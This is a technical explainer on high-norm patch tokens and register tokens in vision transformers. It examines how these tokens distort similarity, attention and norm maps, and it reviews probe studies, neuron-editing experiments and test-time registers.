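# High-norm patch tokens, register tokens and the reliability of similarity maps in vision transformers

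## Patch tokens and the maps used to locate concepts

A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and keeps a vector, called a patch token, for each one. Because each patch token corresponds to a known place in the image, researchers can compare all the tokens with a reference, such as the token of a patch on a dog's ear or the word "dog", and display the similarity scores as a map. They then take the bright region to be where the dog is. Some methods for finding objects without labelled training data use these maps, as do many attempts to interpret what a model has picked up from an image.

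Maps used to locate concepts sometimes highlight the wrong patches. Many vision transformers use the tokens of a few uninformative patches, often in plain background, to store information about the whole image. These tokens develop very high norms and lose much of the information about their own patch. One remedy is to add register tokens, which are extra input tokens that store the whole-image information instead. How much harm the high-norm tokens do, and how much of it a remedy can undo, depends a good deal on the kind of map.

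### From pixels to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer, by then the standard architecture for language, and applied it directly to image patches. Cutting an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels gives

N = HW / P²

patches. At 224 × 224 pixels and P = 14 that makes a 16 × 16 grid, or 256 patches. With P = 16 there are 196, and with P = 8 there are 784. A map drawn from the tokens has exactly this many cells, however smooth it looks after somebody has enlarged it for a figure.

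Each patch starts as a list of pixel values (14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers for a colour image), which a learned matrix turns into a vector with D entries. D is 768 in the "Base" size of the model, 1,024 in "Large" and 1,280 in "Huge". The network adds a learned position vector to each patch's vector, because the pixel values don't indicate where the patch is in the image. It also puts one more vector of the same size, the class token ([CLS]), before the patch tokens. The class token starts from the same learned value for every image rather than from a patch, and its final state represents the whole image.

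All the tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in Base and 32 in Huge. Each layer makes two additions to every token z:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN is layer normalization, a rescaling step that matters later on. In the attention step, learned matrices turn each token into three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

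Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a query and the sum runs over all tokens. Token i then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Several of these computations, called heads, run side by side, and another learned matrix combines their results. The MLP is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately, so attention is the only step in which information moves from one place in the picture to another.

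There is some reason to expect a patch token to still describe its own patch after the final layer. Each layer adds to the token instead of replacing it, so the patch's original content has a direct path to the output. But the architecture doesn't guarantee this. Attention has no built-in preference for nearby patches, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads that spread their weight over most of the image even in the lowest layers.

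### What the training rewards

Whatever further pressure there is has to come from training. The models in the later sections belong mostly to four families:

- In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), Caron, Touvron and colleagues trained DINO without labels, by having a student network match, from one crop of an image, the output of a slowly changing teacher network for another crop of the same image.
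- Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, kept that image-level objective and added a patch-level one, in which the student receives an image with some patches masked and has to match the teacher's outputs at those patches.
- Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP to tell which text goes with which image, using 400 million pairs, and OpenCLIP is an open-source version of the method that *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) extended to as many as two billion pairs.
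- Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022), in *DeiT III*, trained on the class labels of ImageNet, a large collection of annotated photographs.

Of these, only DINOv2 has a training objective that applies to the output patch tokens. The other models' objectives score one vector per image. When that vector is the class token, the patch tokens affect the score only through the information the class token takes from them inside the network, so training does not directly constrain what they contain at the output.

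This seems to matter even for tokens with normal norms. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, trained a linear classifier to predict a token's grid position from the token alone. On these tokens, it was right 28% of the time for the small DINOv2, 7.5% for a medium DeiT-III and 6.8% for the Base OpenCLIP, even though DINOv2 had the largest grid. Reconstructing a patch's pixels from its token also worked best for DINOv2. They attribute these results to the patch-level objective, which is plausible, although the three models also differ in their training data.

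### Five ways to draw a map

Write xᵢ for the output token of patch i and r for the reference vector. There are two common ways to compare them. One is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

r · xᵢ = ‖r‖ ‖xᵢ‖ cos θᵢ

Here ‖x‖ is the length, or norm, of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and θᵢ is the angle between the two. The other is cosine similarity, which divides the lengths out again:

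cos(r, xᵢ) = (r · xᵢ) / (‖r‖ ‖xᵢ‖)

Scaling a patch token by ten multiplies its dot product with another vector by ten but leaves their cosine similarity unchanged. Papers often call both measures "similarity", although the choice between them makes a large difference for high-norm tokens.

**Patch-to-patch similarity** takes its reference from the image itself. The researcher picks a patch j and computes

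s(i) = cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)

for every i. Repeating this for every j fills the Gram matrix, the table of similarities between all pairs of patches, which has 65,536 entries for a grid of 256. The vectors need not be output tokens. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, used keys from the attention step for one model and values for two others when they ran an object-discovery method on such a table. A result for keys does not automatically carry over to values or to output tokens.

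**Class-to-patch similarity** uses the class token c:

s(i) = cos(xᵢ, c)

This number is also called the Patch Score. It is high where a patch token resembles the summary of the whole image. If the image has one main subject, a reader might assume that high scores mark its location.

**Text-to-patch similarity** is the version that can search for a named concept. CLIP turns a text into a vector t and uses a learned matrix W to bring the image into the same space, so the map is

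s(i) = cos(W xᵢ, t)

with xᵢ normally taken after the final layer normalization. The formula is the one Radford and colleagues use in training, with a patch token put where the vector for the whole image should be. CLIP's training compares only one vector per image with the text. If W xᵢ turns out to be a sensible description of patch i, that is a fortunate side effect.

An **attention map** shows weights instead of similarities to a fixed vector. The usual one takes the query of the class token in the last layer:

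a(i) = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d)

Baxevanakis and colleagues, following Darcet and colleagues, average the attention weights over the heads, while Caron and colleagues also look at single heads. The weights from one token add up to 1, so if one patch gets 40% of the weight, all the other tokens together get 60%. One strong peak therefore dims the rest of the map even if nothing about the rest has changed.

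The **norm map** has no reference at all:

n(i) = ‖xᵢ‖

A map of token norms shows which patch tokens are unusually long, but it cannot locate a concept. Some papers call it a feature map, a name that others use for almost any picture of patch tokens.

For all of these maps except the norm map, people take the concept to be where the map is highest. They use either the single highest patch or every patch above a threshold. Caron and colleagues read the class token's attention in DINO as an outline of the objects in the image. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) compares thresholded attention masks with the true regions using Jaccard similarity, the area that two regions share as a percentage of the area they cover together. DINO scores 45.9 and a vision transformer trained with labels scores 27.3. So the attention map does carry information about location, at least in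 DINO. But DINO is the only one of the four families in which Darcet and colleagues saw no stray peaks in the attention maps. The scores are also averages over many images, so they don't show whether the highest point of a particular map lies on the object.

Using a similarity map to locate a concept assumes that each patch token describes its own patch, though papers seldom state this. A high similarity at patch i is then evidence about the pixels there. But if the token holds something else, the similarity may be real without being evidence about that patch. Attention maps need a related assumption, that the class token draws on a patch because of what the image shows there.

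### Errors of length and errors of direction

This can fail in at least two ways. Suppose the reference is a query vector of length 1 that stands for "dog", and the image shows a dog in front of a plain wall.

| Invented patch token | Norm | Cosine to the query | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the dog | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| On the wall, very long | 500 | 0.1 | 50 |
| On the wall, very long, with whole-image content | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |

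In the first two rows, the wall token's direction is far from the query's, but its norm is large enough that the dot-product map peaks on the wall. The cosine map peaks on the dog, which scores 0.6 against the wall's 0.1. The error comes from the wall token's norm, so dividing by the norm corrects it completely.

If the third row replaces the second, the wall token stores information about the whole image, which shows a dog. A summary of the whole image may well lie closer to "dog" than the token of any single patch of fur does, hence the 0.8. Both maps now peak on the wall. Normalizing no longer helps because the error is in the vector's direction, and the vector points towards the query. The cosine map also divides out the token's unusual length, which might have made somebody suspicious.

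In a real network the two errors are hard to separate, because layers add vectors to a token, and an addition that makes the token longer also changes its direction unless the added vector points the same way as the token. For example, the dog token has norm 50 and cosine 0.6 with the query. If a layer adds a vector of length 497.5 at right angles to both the token and the query, the norm rises to 500 and the dot product stays at 30, so the cosine falls to 0.06. A cosine map would then show a low value at the dog.

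The effect on a whole image is larger than the number of long tokens suggests. Take 256 patches, again invented, with 5 tokens of norm 500 and 251 of norm 50. These proportions are close to what Darcet and colleagues report for DINOv2, where about 2% of tokens had roughly ten times the usual norm. The squared lengths add up as follows:

5 × 500² = 1,250,000

251 × 50² = 627,500

So 2% of the tokens hold about two thirds of the total, and any method that works with squared lengths will mostly describe those five. Principal component analysis is one such method. It finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, measured in squares. If the five long tokens point roughly the same way, the first component will lie close to their shared direction, because all the other tokens together have only half as much squared length. Subtracting the average token first, as the method does,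 hardly changes this. Oquab and colleagues illustrate DINOv2 with maps of the first three components and remove the background by thresholding the first. In the invented image, that threshold would separate five patches of wall from everything else, including the dog.

Outliers also make colour scales harder to read. On a norm map whose scale runs from 0 to 500, the ordinary patches all fall near a tenth of the range, and two patches with norms of 45 and 55 differ by only 2% of it, which is hard to see. Baxevanakis and colleagues report that in real maps, the values of other patches are too low to show up clearly next to an outlier. A map that looks empty apart from a few dots may therefore contain a good outline of the dog that is too faint to see.

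### What the final layer normalization changes

Dosovitskiy and colleagues apply layer normalization before every attention and MLP step and once more at the output. For a token x it computes, entry by entry,

LN(x) = g (x − m) / s + b

where m is the mean of the token's own D entries, s is their standard deviation, and g and b are learned vectors that are the same for all tokens. Multiplying x by ten multiplies both x − m and s by ten, and the factor cancels. Before g and b come in, every token leaves this step with length √D, which is 32 for a Large model, whether it arrived with norm 50 or norm 500. The learned vectors bring back some variation, but it depends on the token's direction and no longer on its original length.

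Layer normalization therefore corrects the error caused by token length, much as the cosine does. This is also why Darcet et al. and Baxevanakis et al. measure norms before the final normalization. Someone who draws a norm map from the normalized output could easily miss a model's high-norm tokens.

Subtracting the mean and rescaling the entries does not correct the error in direction. It will shift the cosines somewhat, so the 0.8 in the example might become 0.75 or 0.85. But because it works on one token at a time and has no access to the pixels, it cannot restore local content that the token has lost.

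Layer normalization also affects attention maps. Queries and keys are computed from normalized tokens, so a token gets no extra attention merely for being long. When a long token does get a lot of attention, the reason is its direction and how the learned matrices transform it. A token of normal length can get just as much, as Baxevanakis and colleagues found in the Large DINOv2, where a dominant peak in the attention map had no counterpart in the norm map. They call such a token a "high-attention" token and reserve "high-norm" for tokens that are actually long.

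## High-norm patch tokens in DINOv2

Darcet and colleagues found that DINOv2 did no better than models trained with labels when used with LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by drawing a box around them using only the similarities between patches. This was unexpected because DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, worked well with LOST, and DINOv2's patch tokens do well at segmentation and depth estimation with only a linear layer on top.

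To find out why, they drew norm maps for the two models. No patch stood out in the DINO map, but a few patches in the DINOv2 map had norms far above those of the surrounding patches. Across a small set of images, most DINOv2 patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, and a separate group had much higher norms. They chose a cutoff of 150 by hand to divide the groups, and 2.37% of all tokens were above it, or about six patches in a 16 × 16 grid. In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) later measured the giant DINOv2 on 500 ImageNet photographs and found an average norm of 434.0 for the high-norm tokens and 57.6 for the others.

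### Where and when the tokens form

High-norm patch tokens start to separate from the rest around layer 15 of the 40-layer giant DINOv2. Darcet and colleagues saw none during the first third of training. Of the six model sizes they compared, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had them.

The contrast with DINO could be due to model size alone, because the DINO model in the comparison was a Base model, and DINOv2 has no separate high-norm group at that size either. But size isn't the only factor across model families. OpenCLIP and DeiT-III already have outliers at Base size, while masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden pixels, showed no artifacts even at Large size. Darcet and colleagues suspect that this is because the autoencoders' training objective is purely local and doesn't require a summary of the image. That may be right, but DINO has no outliers even though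 its objective scores only the whole image. Darcet and colleagues say they could not fully determine which aspects of training matter.

Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the patch embedding, before any layer had mixed information between patches. The patches that later became high-norm were very similar to their neighbours, as patches of sky or wall would be. The model loses little information by discarding such a patch's content, since the patches next to it contain nearly the same thing. High-norm tokens also form more often near the border of the image than in the centre, probably because people tend to put the subject of a photograph in the middle.

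Part of the pattern came from the training code rather than image content. In the official DINOv2, the positions of the outliers formed vertical stripes, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens had a high norm. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to code that shrank the grid of position vectors from 16 × 16 to 7 × 7 without the smoothing (antialiasing) that normally accompanies resizing. Adding antialiasing removed the stripes, but the outliers remained.

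### What the tokens contain

Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models, called probes, on the high-norm tokens and on the other patch tokens to compare what information they hold. Two of the probes tested for local information.

The first classifier predicts a token's position in the grid. It was right for 41.7% of normal tokens and 22.8% of high-norm ones, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09 patches respectively. The network adds a position vector to every patch at the start, so later layers must have removed some of this information from the high-norm tokens or made it harder for a linear model to extract. Some of it seems to remain, since random guessing on a 16 × 16 grid would be right only 0.4% of the time. However, part of the remaining accuracy may come from high-norm tokens appearing more often at certain positions, which the classifier could learn.

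The second probe reconstructs the pixels of the patch. The error was 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for high-norm tokens. This gap probably understates how much pixel information high-norm tokens lose, because they mostly occur on plain patches, which should be easier to reconstruct than detailed ones.

To test for whole-image information, they picked one patch token at random from each image, either normal or high-norm, and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on five of their fourteen datasets.

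| Dataset | Normal patch token | High-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| CUB (bird species) | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |

The gap varies widely between datasets. It is largest where the classes are similar, as with two models of airliner, and a patch of fuselage or runway isn't enough to tell them apart. On ImageNet it is only 3.2 points. The class of a CIFAR-10 image can be predicted from one normal token 97.1% of the time, so normal tokens also hold a good deal of information about the whole image. They hold less than high-norm tokens do, and the difference is very large for Cars and Aircraft.

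Later measurements also found that high-norm tokens score higher than normal ones, but the size of the gap varies. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on the giant DINOv2 and got 50.0% for normal tokens and 68.3% for high-norm ones. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) used the Large DINOv2 and took a patch from the centre of the image as their normal token. The outlier scored 84.5%, 11 points above the central token's 73.3% and only about a point below the class token's 85.6%. This is a harder comparison for the outlier than one with a random patch, because a central patch is more likely to lie on the subject.

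### What this does to a map

A high-norm token in the sky behind an aircraft contains little information about the sky at that spot, but a linear classifier can often identify the aircraft model from it. The token can therefore direct a reader to the wrong part of the image, like the invented wall token with whole-image content.

The value a cosine map shows at such a patch also depends on the token's direction. Wang and colleagues found that, within one image, the high-norm tokens of the giant DINOv2 were on average only 3.1 degrees apart, compared with 72.8 degrees for all patch tokens. They then averaged the high-norm tokens of each image and compared these averages between unrelated photographs. The mean angle was 5.5 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.995.

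So if the reference patch is an outlier, a cosine map of these tokens will show high similarity to all the other outliers in the image, whatever the patches show. With a fixed reference from elsewhere, a change of 5.5 degrees in a token's direction can change its cosine by at most about 0.1, so the outliers would get nearly the same score in every image. These numbers apply to tokens before the final layer normalization. Its learned scaling can widen the angles, so a map made after it may look different.

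Wang and colleagues conclude that the high-norm tokens contain essentially no information about the input, local or global. This doesn't follow from the angles. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart still differ by a vector of length

2 × 434 × sin(2.75°) ≈ 42

and an entire normal token has an average norm of only 57.6. A linear classifier can ignore the large part that all the outliers share and use the difference. That is presumably how the Aircraft classifier reaches 79.1% with tokens that all point nearly the same way.

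### Storage, or something to attend to

To explain these findings, Darcet and colleagues hypothesized that large models, when trained for long enough, learn to recognize redundant patches and use their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. If this is right, a model that can store this information elsewhere should not use its patch tokens for it.

A DINOv2 trained with one register token no longer had high-norm patch tokens. A classifier using only the register reached 71.1% on Aircraft, close to the 73.3% for outlier patches in the same model trained without a register. The ordinary patch tokens changed very little. In a separate comparison, the position probe was right for 66.3% of ordinary tokens with no registers and 65.8% with four. So the register seems to take over whatever the outliers did.

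Wang and colleagues instead attribute the high-norm tokens to the network's weights. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix turns it towards the direction that the matrix stretches most, and lengthens it if the stretching factor is above 1. They approximated each DINOv2 layer by a single matrix, multiplied these matrices together, and computed the direction that the product stretches most. From about layer 20 on, this direction was very close to that of the actual high-norm tokens, even though the calculation used no images. This explains why the tokens share a direction, and perhaps why their norms are high. It doesn't explain why only some patches become high-norm, and the tokens could still have a smaller image-dependent part that stores information.

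The harder question for the storage hypothesis is whether the model uses the information in the high-norm tokens. Jiang and colleagues have the most direct evidence, from a Base OpenCLIP model. When they switched off the few neurons that produce these tokens, ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%. They then gave each attention head one extra key and one extra value, both averaged over 1,000 images and fixed for every input, and accuracy returned to its original level. A constant cannot store anything about a particular image, so for this task the model apparently needs a place to direct its attention but not the image-specific content. It would be useful to repeat the experiment on DINOv2 with a task that depends on the patch tokens.

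Other results also suggest that the content matters less than the probes imply. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained a classifier on the class token and the average patch token of DINOv2 models with registers, then added the registers to its input. ImageNet accuracy went from 82.28% to 82.12% for the Small model and from 86.62% to 86.74% for the Large one, so the registers gave the classifier little useful information about the class that it couldn't already get from the other tokens. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) warns about a common test of this dependence, in which researchers replace the registers with zeros and measure the drop in performance. Zeros are an unusual input for the later layers, so the replacement itself can cause part of the drop.

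That high-norm tokens hold information about the whole image seems well established. That the model retrieves it from them is much less so.

### Smaller models and other architectures

The rule that only large models have these tokens did not survive the reproductions. Bach, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, found them in a small DeiT-III and report that registers alleviated them only partially, where Darcet and colleagues had seen them disappear from larger models. Baxevanakis and colleagues found at least as many in the Base OpenCLIP as in the Huge one. (The two reproductions share an author, so they are not fully independent.)

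Baxevanakis and colleagues also ran the three probes on six models. In each model, they labelled the 2% of tokens with the highest norms as outliers. Each cell below gives the result for normal tokens first, then for outliers.

| Model | ImageNet class from one token (%) | Grid position (%) | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant | 50.0 / 68.3 | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 |
| OpenCLIP Base | 59.2 / 69.5 | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 |
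| DeiT-III medium | 69.2 / 79.0 | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 |
| DINOv2 small | 55.6 / 57.0 | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 |
| Swin small | 74.1 / 76.2 | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3 / 63.5 | 37.8 / 100 | 3,826 / 5,132 |

The giant DINOv2 reproduces the original result, with an even larger loss of positional information. In OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, the outliers give about ten points better classification accuracy and much worse pixel reconstruction, as the original account predicts. The position results don't fit as well. Baxevanakis and colleagues count OpenCLIP as supporting the claim that outliers lose positional information, but the position probe is more accurate on its outliers, and accuracy is the measure they say they prioritize. The probe's average error on OpenCLIP outliers is 6.38 patches, worse than the 5.35 for always guessing the centre, so it tends to be far off when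 it is wrong. Both results would make sense if many outliers were concentrated at a few positions, which the probe then guessed too often.

Swin and PVT are hierarchical transformers without a class token. They start with a fine grid of patches and merge it into coarser grids in later layers. Both have high-norm tokens, but with different properties. In Swin, these tokens cover coherent regions of the image and are slightly better than other tokens for pixel reconstruction and classification. In PVT, they are worse for both tasks, but the probe predicts their position correctly every time.

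Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute PVT's perfect score to its convolutions, which preserve spatial relations, but its small final grid may be a simpler explanation. The grid is 7 × 7, so the top 2% of tokens is about one token per image. If the highest-norm token is always in the same cell, a classifier can score 100% by always predicting that cell, and the score is not evidence about what the token contains. Counting how many outliers fall in each cell would show whether this is the case.

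Outside transformers, a high norm is even less informative by itself. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) classifies images using only the highest-norm 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens in two models derived from Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Adding tokens beyond the top 5% lowers accuracy in MambaOut but raises it in VMamba, so VMamba's class information is not concentrated in its highest-norm tokens.

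### Attention peaks without long tokens

In the giant DINOv2 model, the norm map and the attention map look nearly the same, so Darcet and colleagues could treat "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" as one thing. The two maps can differ in the Large model, where Baxevanakis and colleagues found an attention peak on a token whose norm appeared normal.

The choice of layer may explain the mismatch. Jiang and colleagues measured the largest patch norm at each of the same model's 24 layers, numbered from 0. It jumps at the MLP of layer 17, and the class token's attention begins to concentrate on a few patches soon afterwards. The largest norm falls so much in the last layer that they found it difficult to tell outliers from normal patches there, so they identified the outliers at layer 22, the second to last.

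The last layer's attention weights are computed from the tokens that enter it, while the usual norm map shows the tokens that leave it. A token that has a high norm when it enters and a lower one when it leaves will therefore produce an attention peak that doesn't appear in the norm map. Norm maps from layer 22 for these images would show whether this happened. The mismatch is also incomplete, since Baxevanakis and colleagues write in an appendix that a very small number of high-norm tokens persist in the Large model's final norm map.

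Still, attention artifacts and norm artifacts would be worth distinguishing even if every attention peak lay on a token that had a high norm at some point, because the norms of a token's key and value can be quite different from the norm of the token itself. In the Large DINOv2, Baxevanakis and colleagues found tokens whose keys had unusually high norms and whose values had unusually low norms. A high-norm key can produce a large attention weight, but if the value has a low norm, the class token may not receive much from that token. In the Base OpenCLIP, the tokens that end up with high norms have low-norm keys, queries and values in the last layer. No pattern held across the models.

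### Choosing a threshold

All of these results depend on which tokens the researchers counted as high-norm. The cutoff of 150 works for the giant DINOv2 because the model's token norms fall into two separate groups, so moving the cutoff somewhat would change little. The same cutoff doesn't transfer to other models. Jiang and colleagues used 75 for the Base OpenCLIP. In the small DeiT-III, most norms lie between 200 and 900, so a cutoff of 150 would label nearly every token an outlier.

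A percentile avoids this problem, but it labels some tokens as outliers in every model, even when they are just the upper end of one continuous group. Baxevanakis and colleagues included the small DINOv2 because its norm map has no artifacts. Its top 2% of tokens are barely better than other tokens at classification (57.0% against 55.6%), but they are nine points worse at predicting position, and their pixel error is over a third higher. Someone who ran only the two local probes could easily conclude that this model has the same kind of high-norm tokens as the giant one. Of the three probes, only single-token classification separates the two cases.

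A percentile cutoff can also be too strict. If 5% of a model's tokens were high-norm, a top-2% rule would classify more than half of them as normal, and the measured difference between the groups would shrink.

Whether a model has high-norm tokens can depend on the definition, as the small DeiT-III shows. Bach and colleagues report that it has them. Baxevanakis and colleagues plotted the norms for a model of that type, and their plot shows a single broad group with a tail from 900 to about 1,400. The norm map looks noisy but has no distinct spots. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a long tail is weaker evidence than a separate group that some patches have taken on a different role.

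Wang and colleagues identify tokens by their alignment with the direction computed from the weights, rather than by their norm. They select tokens whose alignment is more than four standard deviations from the image's average. Unlike a percentile cutoff, this rule may select no tokens in an image. It requires knowing the direction for each layer, which they computed only for DINOv2.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) takes the share of high-norm tokens measured at the output of the giant DINOv2, 2.37%, and uses it as a percentile cutoff at layer 8 of the small one. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a token down into a small number of active features, it concludes that outliers mainly carry texture and background. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) instead uses sparse autoencoders to look for features with whole-image information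 in CLIP's outliers. Darcet and colleagues found no separate high-norm group at the output of the small DINOv2. There could be one at layer 8, but showing that would take a histogram of the norms at that layer, not a percentile cutoff. Without one, the texture result may describe ordinary patch tokens with somewhat higher norms than the rest.

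## Moving high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP by editing a few neurons

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing high-norm tokens with other tokens, without changing where the high-norm tokens form. Jiang and colleagues found a few neurons in the Base OpenCLIP model that determine which tokens become high-norm, and by editing those neurons' activations they could put the high norms on any patch they chose.

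### Finding the neurons

The Base OpenCLIP model has 12 layers, numbered here from 0. Jiang and colleagues ran 1,000 ImageNet images through it and recorded the largest patch norm after every attention step and every MLP. This maximum jumped after the MLP of layer 6. The largest attention weight from the class token to any patch rose just afterwards, so the attention sinks (tokens that draw much attention from other tokens whatever their content) appeared after the high-norm tokens.

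An MLP is a natural place to look for the cause, because of how it builds the vector that it adds to a token x:

MLP(x) = Σₙ aₙ(x) wₙ + b

The sum runs over the neurons of the MLP. The activation aₙ(x) is a single number that depends on the token, while the vector wₙ is a trained weight vector that is the same for every token and image. A neuron can therefore only add a multiple of one fixed vector. If its activation is very large at some token, the token's norm grows and its direction shifts towards wₙ.

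In layer 6, fewer than ten neurons had consistently large activations at the patch with the highest norm, and most other neurons had activations close to zero there. Jiang and colleagues mapped the activations of three of the highly active neurons across the image. Each was active at all the outlier positions, including the weaker ones, and at hardly any other patch.

They then wrote a short procedure that finds such neurons automatically:

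1. In each image, mark the patches whose tokens have a norm above 75.
2. For every neuron in layers 0 to 5, average the activation over the marked patches and then over the images.
3. Keep the ten neurons with the highest averages.

Jiang and colleagues call the resulting neurons register neurons. According to their project page, the Base OpenCLIP has about 37,000 neurons. The ten differ from the handful in layer 6 because the search stops one layer before the jump. Editing them still works because changes in layer 5 or below also change the activations in layer 6.

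The procedure ranks neurons only by their activation at outliers, so a neuron that is very active at every patch would also rank high. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a neuron causes the outliers, and editing the neurons gives stronger evidence.

### Choosing where the peaks appear

For each register neuron, Jiang and colleagues copy its highest activation anywhere in the image to a chosen token and set its activation to zero at all other tokens. The pixels, the weights and the activations of all other neurons at that step do not change.

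They tried this with a randomly chosen patch in each image. In the last layer, the chosen patch had a high norm and drew a large share of the class token's attention, while no other patch had a high norm or drew much of that attention.

Two controls replaced the register neurons with the same number of random neurons in each layer. The first gave the chosen patch each random neuron's own highest activation. The second gave it the highest activation of the corresponding register neuron, so the activations were as large as in the real edit. The patch's norm stayed low in both controls, so large activations are not enough and the vectors wₙ must matter. For four register neurons in layer 5, these vectors had unusually large entries at the same few coordinates, including 408 and 579. Jiang and colleagues did not see this pattern for random neurons.

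The experiment also works on the Large DINOv2, with a norm threshold of 150 and 45 neurons from layers up to 17. Choosing several patches at once made the peaks form patterns, including a heart, although nothing in the photograph was heart-shaped. Someone who saw only the attention map would probably look for a heart-shaped object and could not tell from the map that there was none.

A peak in a norm map or an attention map can therefore appear at a patch whose content doesn't explain it. In an unedited model, the positions do depend on the image. High-norm tokens tend to appear at patches that resemble their neighbours, so the peaks indicate where the picture is plain rather than where a concept is. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that when the tokens with the largest activations are masked out, others take their place in a rough order, so a patch may lack a peak only because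 other patches come before it in that order.

### Hiding written text under a high-norm token

Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto patches containing written text to find out what happens to a patch with important content when its token becomes high-norm.

CLIP is known to be misled by words written in images. If somebody writes "pizza" across a photograph of a dog, the model may classify the photograph as pizza. The test set had about 1,000 images, each with a misleading word written over an object from one of 100 classes. For each image, the experiment compared CLIP's vector for the whole image with the text vectors of the true label and the misleading one. The misleading label was the closer match in 50.5% of cases.

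They then used character-recognition software to find the largest region of text and moved the high-norm tokens to the patches in that region. This edit changed roughly 0.02% of the model's neurons and reduced the success rate of the misleading labels to 7.5%. Painting over the text with the region's average colour, which covered about 10% of the image, had about the same effect on CLIP's output, with a success rate of 7.6%.

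The edited model must still have been getting information about the object from the other patches, so the edit had not just damaged it. The model chose the misleading label 7.5% of the time. With only two labels to choose from, a model that could no longer recognize anything would have chosen it about half the time.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the local information is lost from the computation and not transferred elsewhere. This seems right for the output, at least for text in CLIP, but the information may still be in the token, because layers add to a token and don't overwrite it. Layer normalization could explain why information that remains has little effect. Suppose a token of norm 50 represents part of a word, and the register neurons add a fixed vector that brings the norm to 500. Layer normalization then scales the whole token down to the usual length before the next step,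 so the part that represents the word is about a tenth of the size it would have been without the added vector.

This matters for low values in a similarity map as well as for peaks. If a high-norm token falls on a small object, the map may be dark there even though the object is visible. This is probably rare, given where the tokens tend to form, but low similarity at such a patch is poor evidence that the concept is absent.

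### Test-time registers

Jiang and colleagues also use this edit to move the high norms to a token outside the image. They add a token of all zeros, called a test-time register, to the input of a trained model. It passes through the layers with the other tokens, but it has no cell in any map because it doesn't correspond to an image patch.

The high norm and the class token's attention moved to the register, leaving no outliers among the patches. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the model matches images to class names without further training, stayed at 71.3% for the Base OpenCLIP and 76.4% for the Large one. In a segmentation test with a linear layer on top of the patch tokens, the score of the Large DINOv2 rose from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as for the version trained with registers. The Base OpenCLIP went from 40.2 to 40.3. Such small gains are compatible with a full repair of the affected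 patches, since outliers make up only a few per cent of the grid and the score covers all of it. Jiang and colleagues also tried the method in object discovery, in segmentation from attention maps and in LLaVA, a language model that takes images as input. The benefits varied considerably between models and tasks.

A test-time register resembles a trained one in some respects. A linear classifier given only this token reaches 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, against 83.1% for a trained register. Starting the token as zeros, random numbers or the average patch token makes almost no difference. Using more registers also changes little. The contribution of five registers to the other tokens through the last attention step has a cosine similarity of 0.985 to the contribution of one.

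The match is weaker for registers that were present during training. Jiang and colleagues merged the four registers of a trained DINOv2 into one by keeping the entry with the largest absolute value at each coordinate. The merged token's contribution had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with that of the original four, so trained registers seem mostly, but not only, to hold large values. Varma and colleagues also argue that registers and high-norm patch tokens have different roles, because removing features derived from registers disturbs the model's representations much more than removing those derived from high-norm patch tokens. The doubt about their percentile cutoff applies here too.

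Deleting the high norms is simpler than moving them, but it lowers accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the register neurons in the Base OpenCLIP, zero-shot accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%, a drop of 15.7 percentage points, or about 20% in relative terms. Adding a constant key and value to each attention head restored the accuracy, so the model needs something to attend to.

### Massive activations as an attention bias

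*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already described this need in language models. In LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, at most four of the roughly 40,000 individual entries in the token vectors output by a layer were enormous. The largest was about 2,000, compared with a median of 0.2. These massive activations always appeared at the same two coordinates, and only in the first token and the first full stop or line break.

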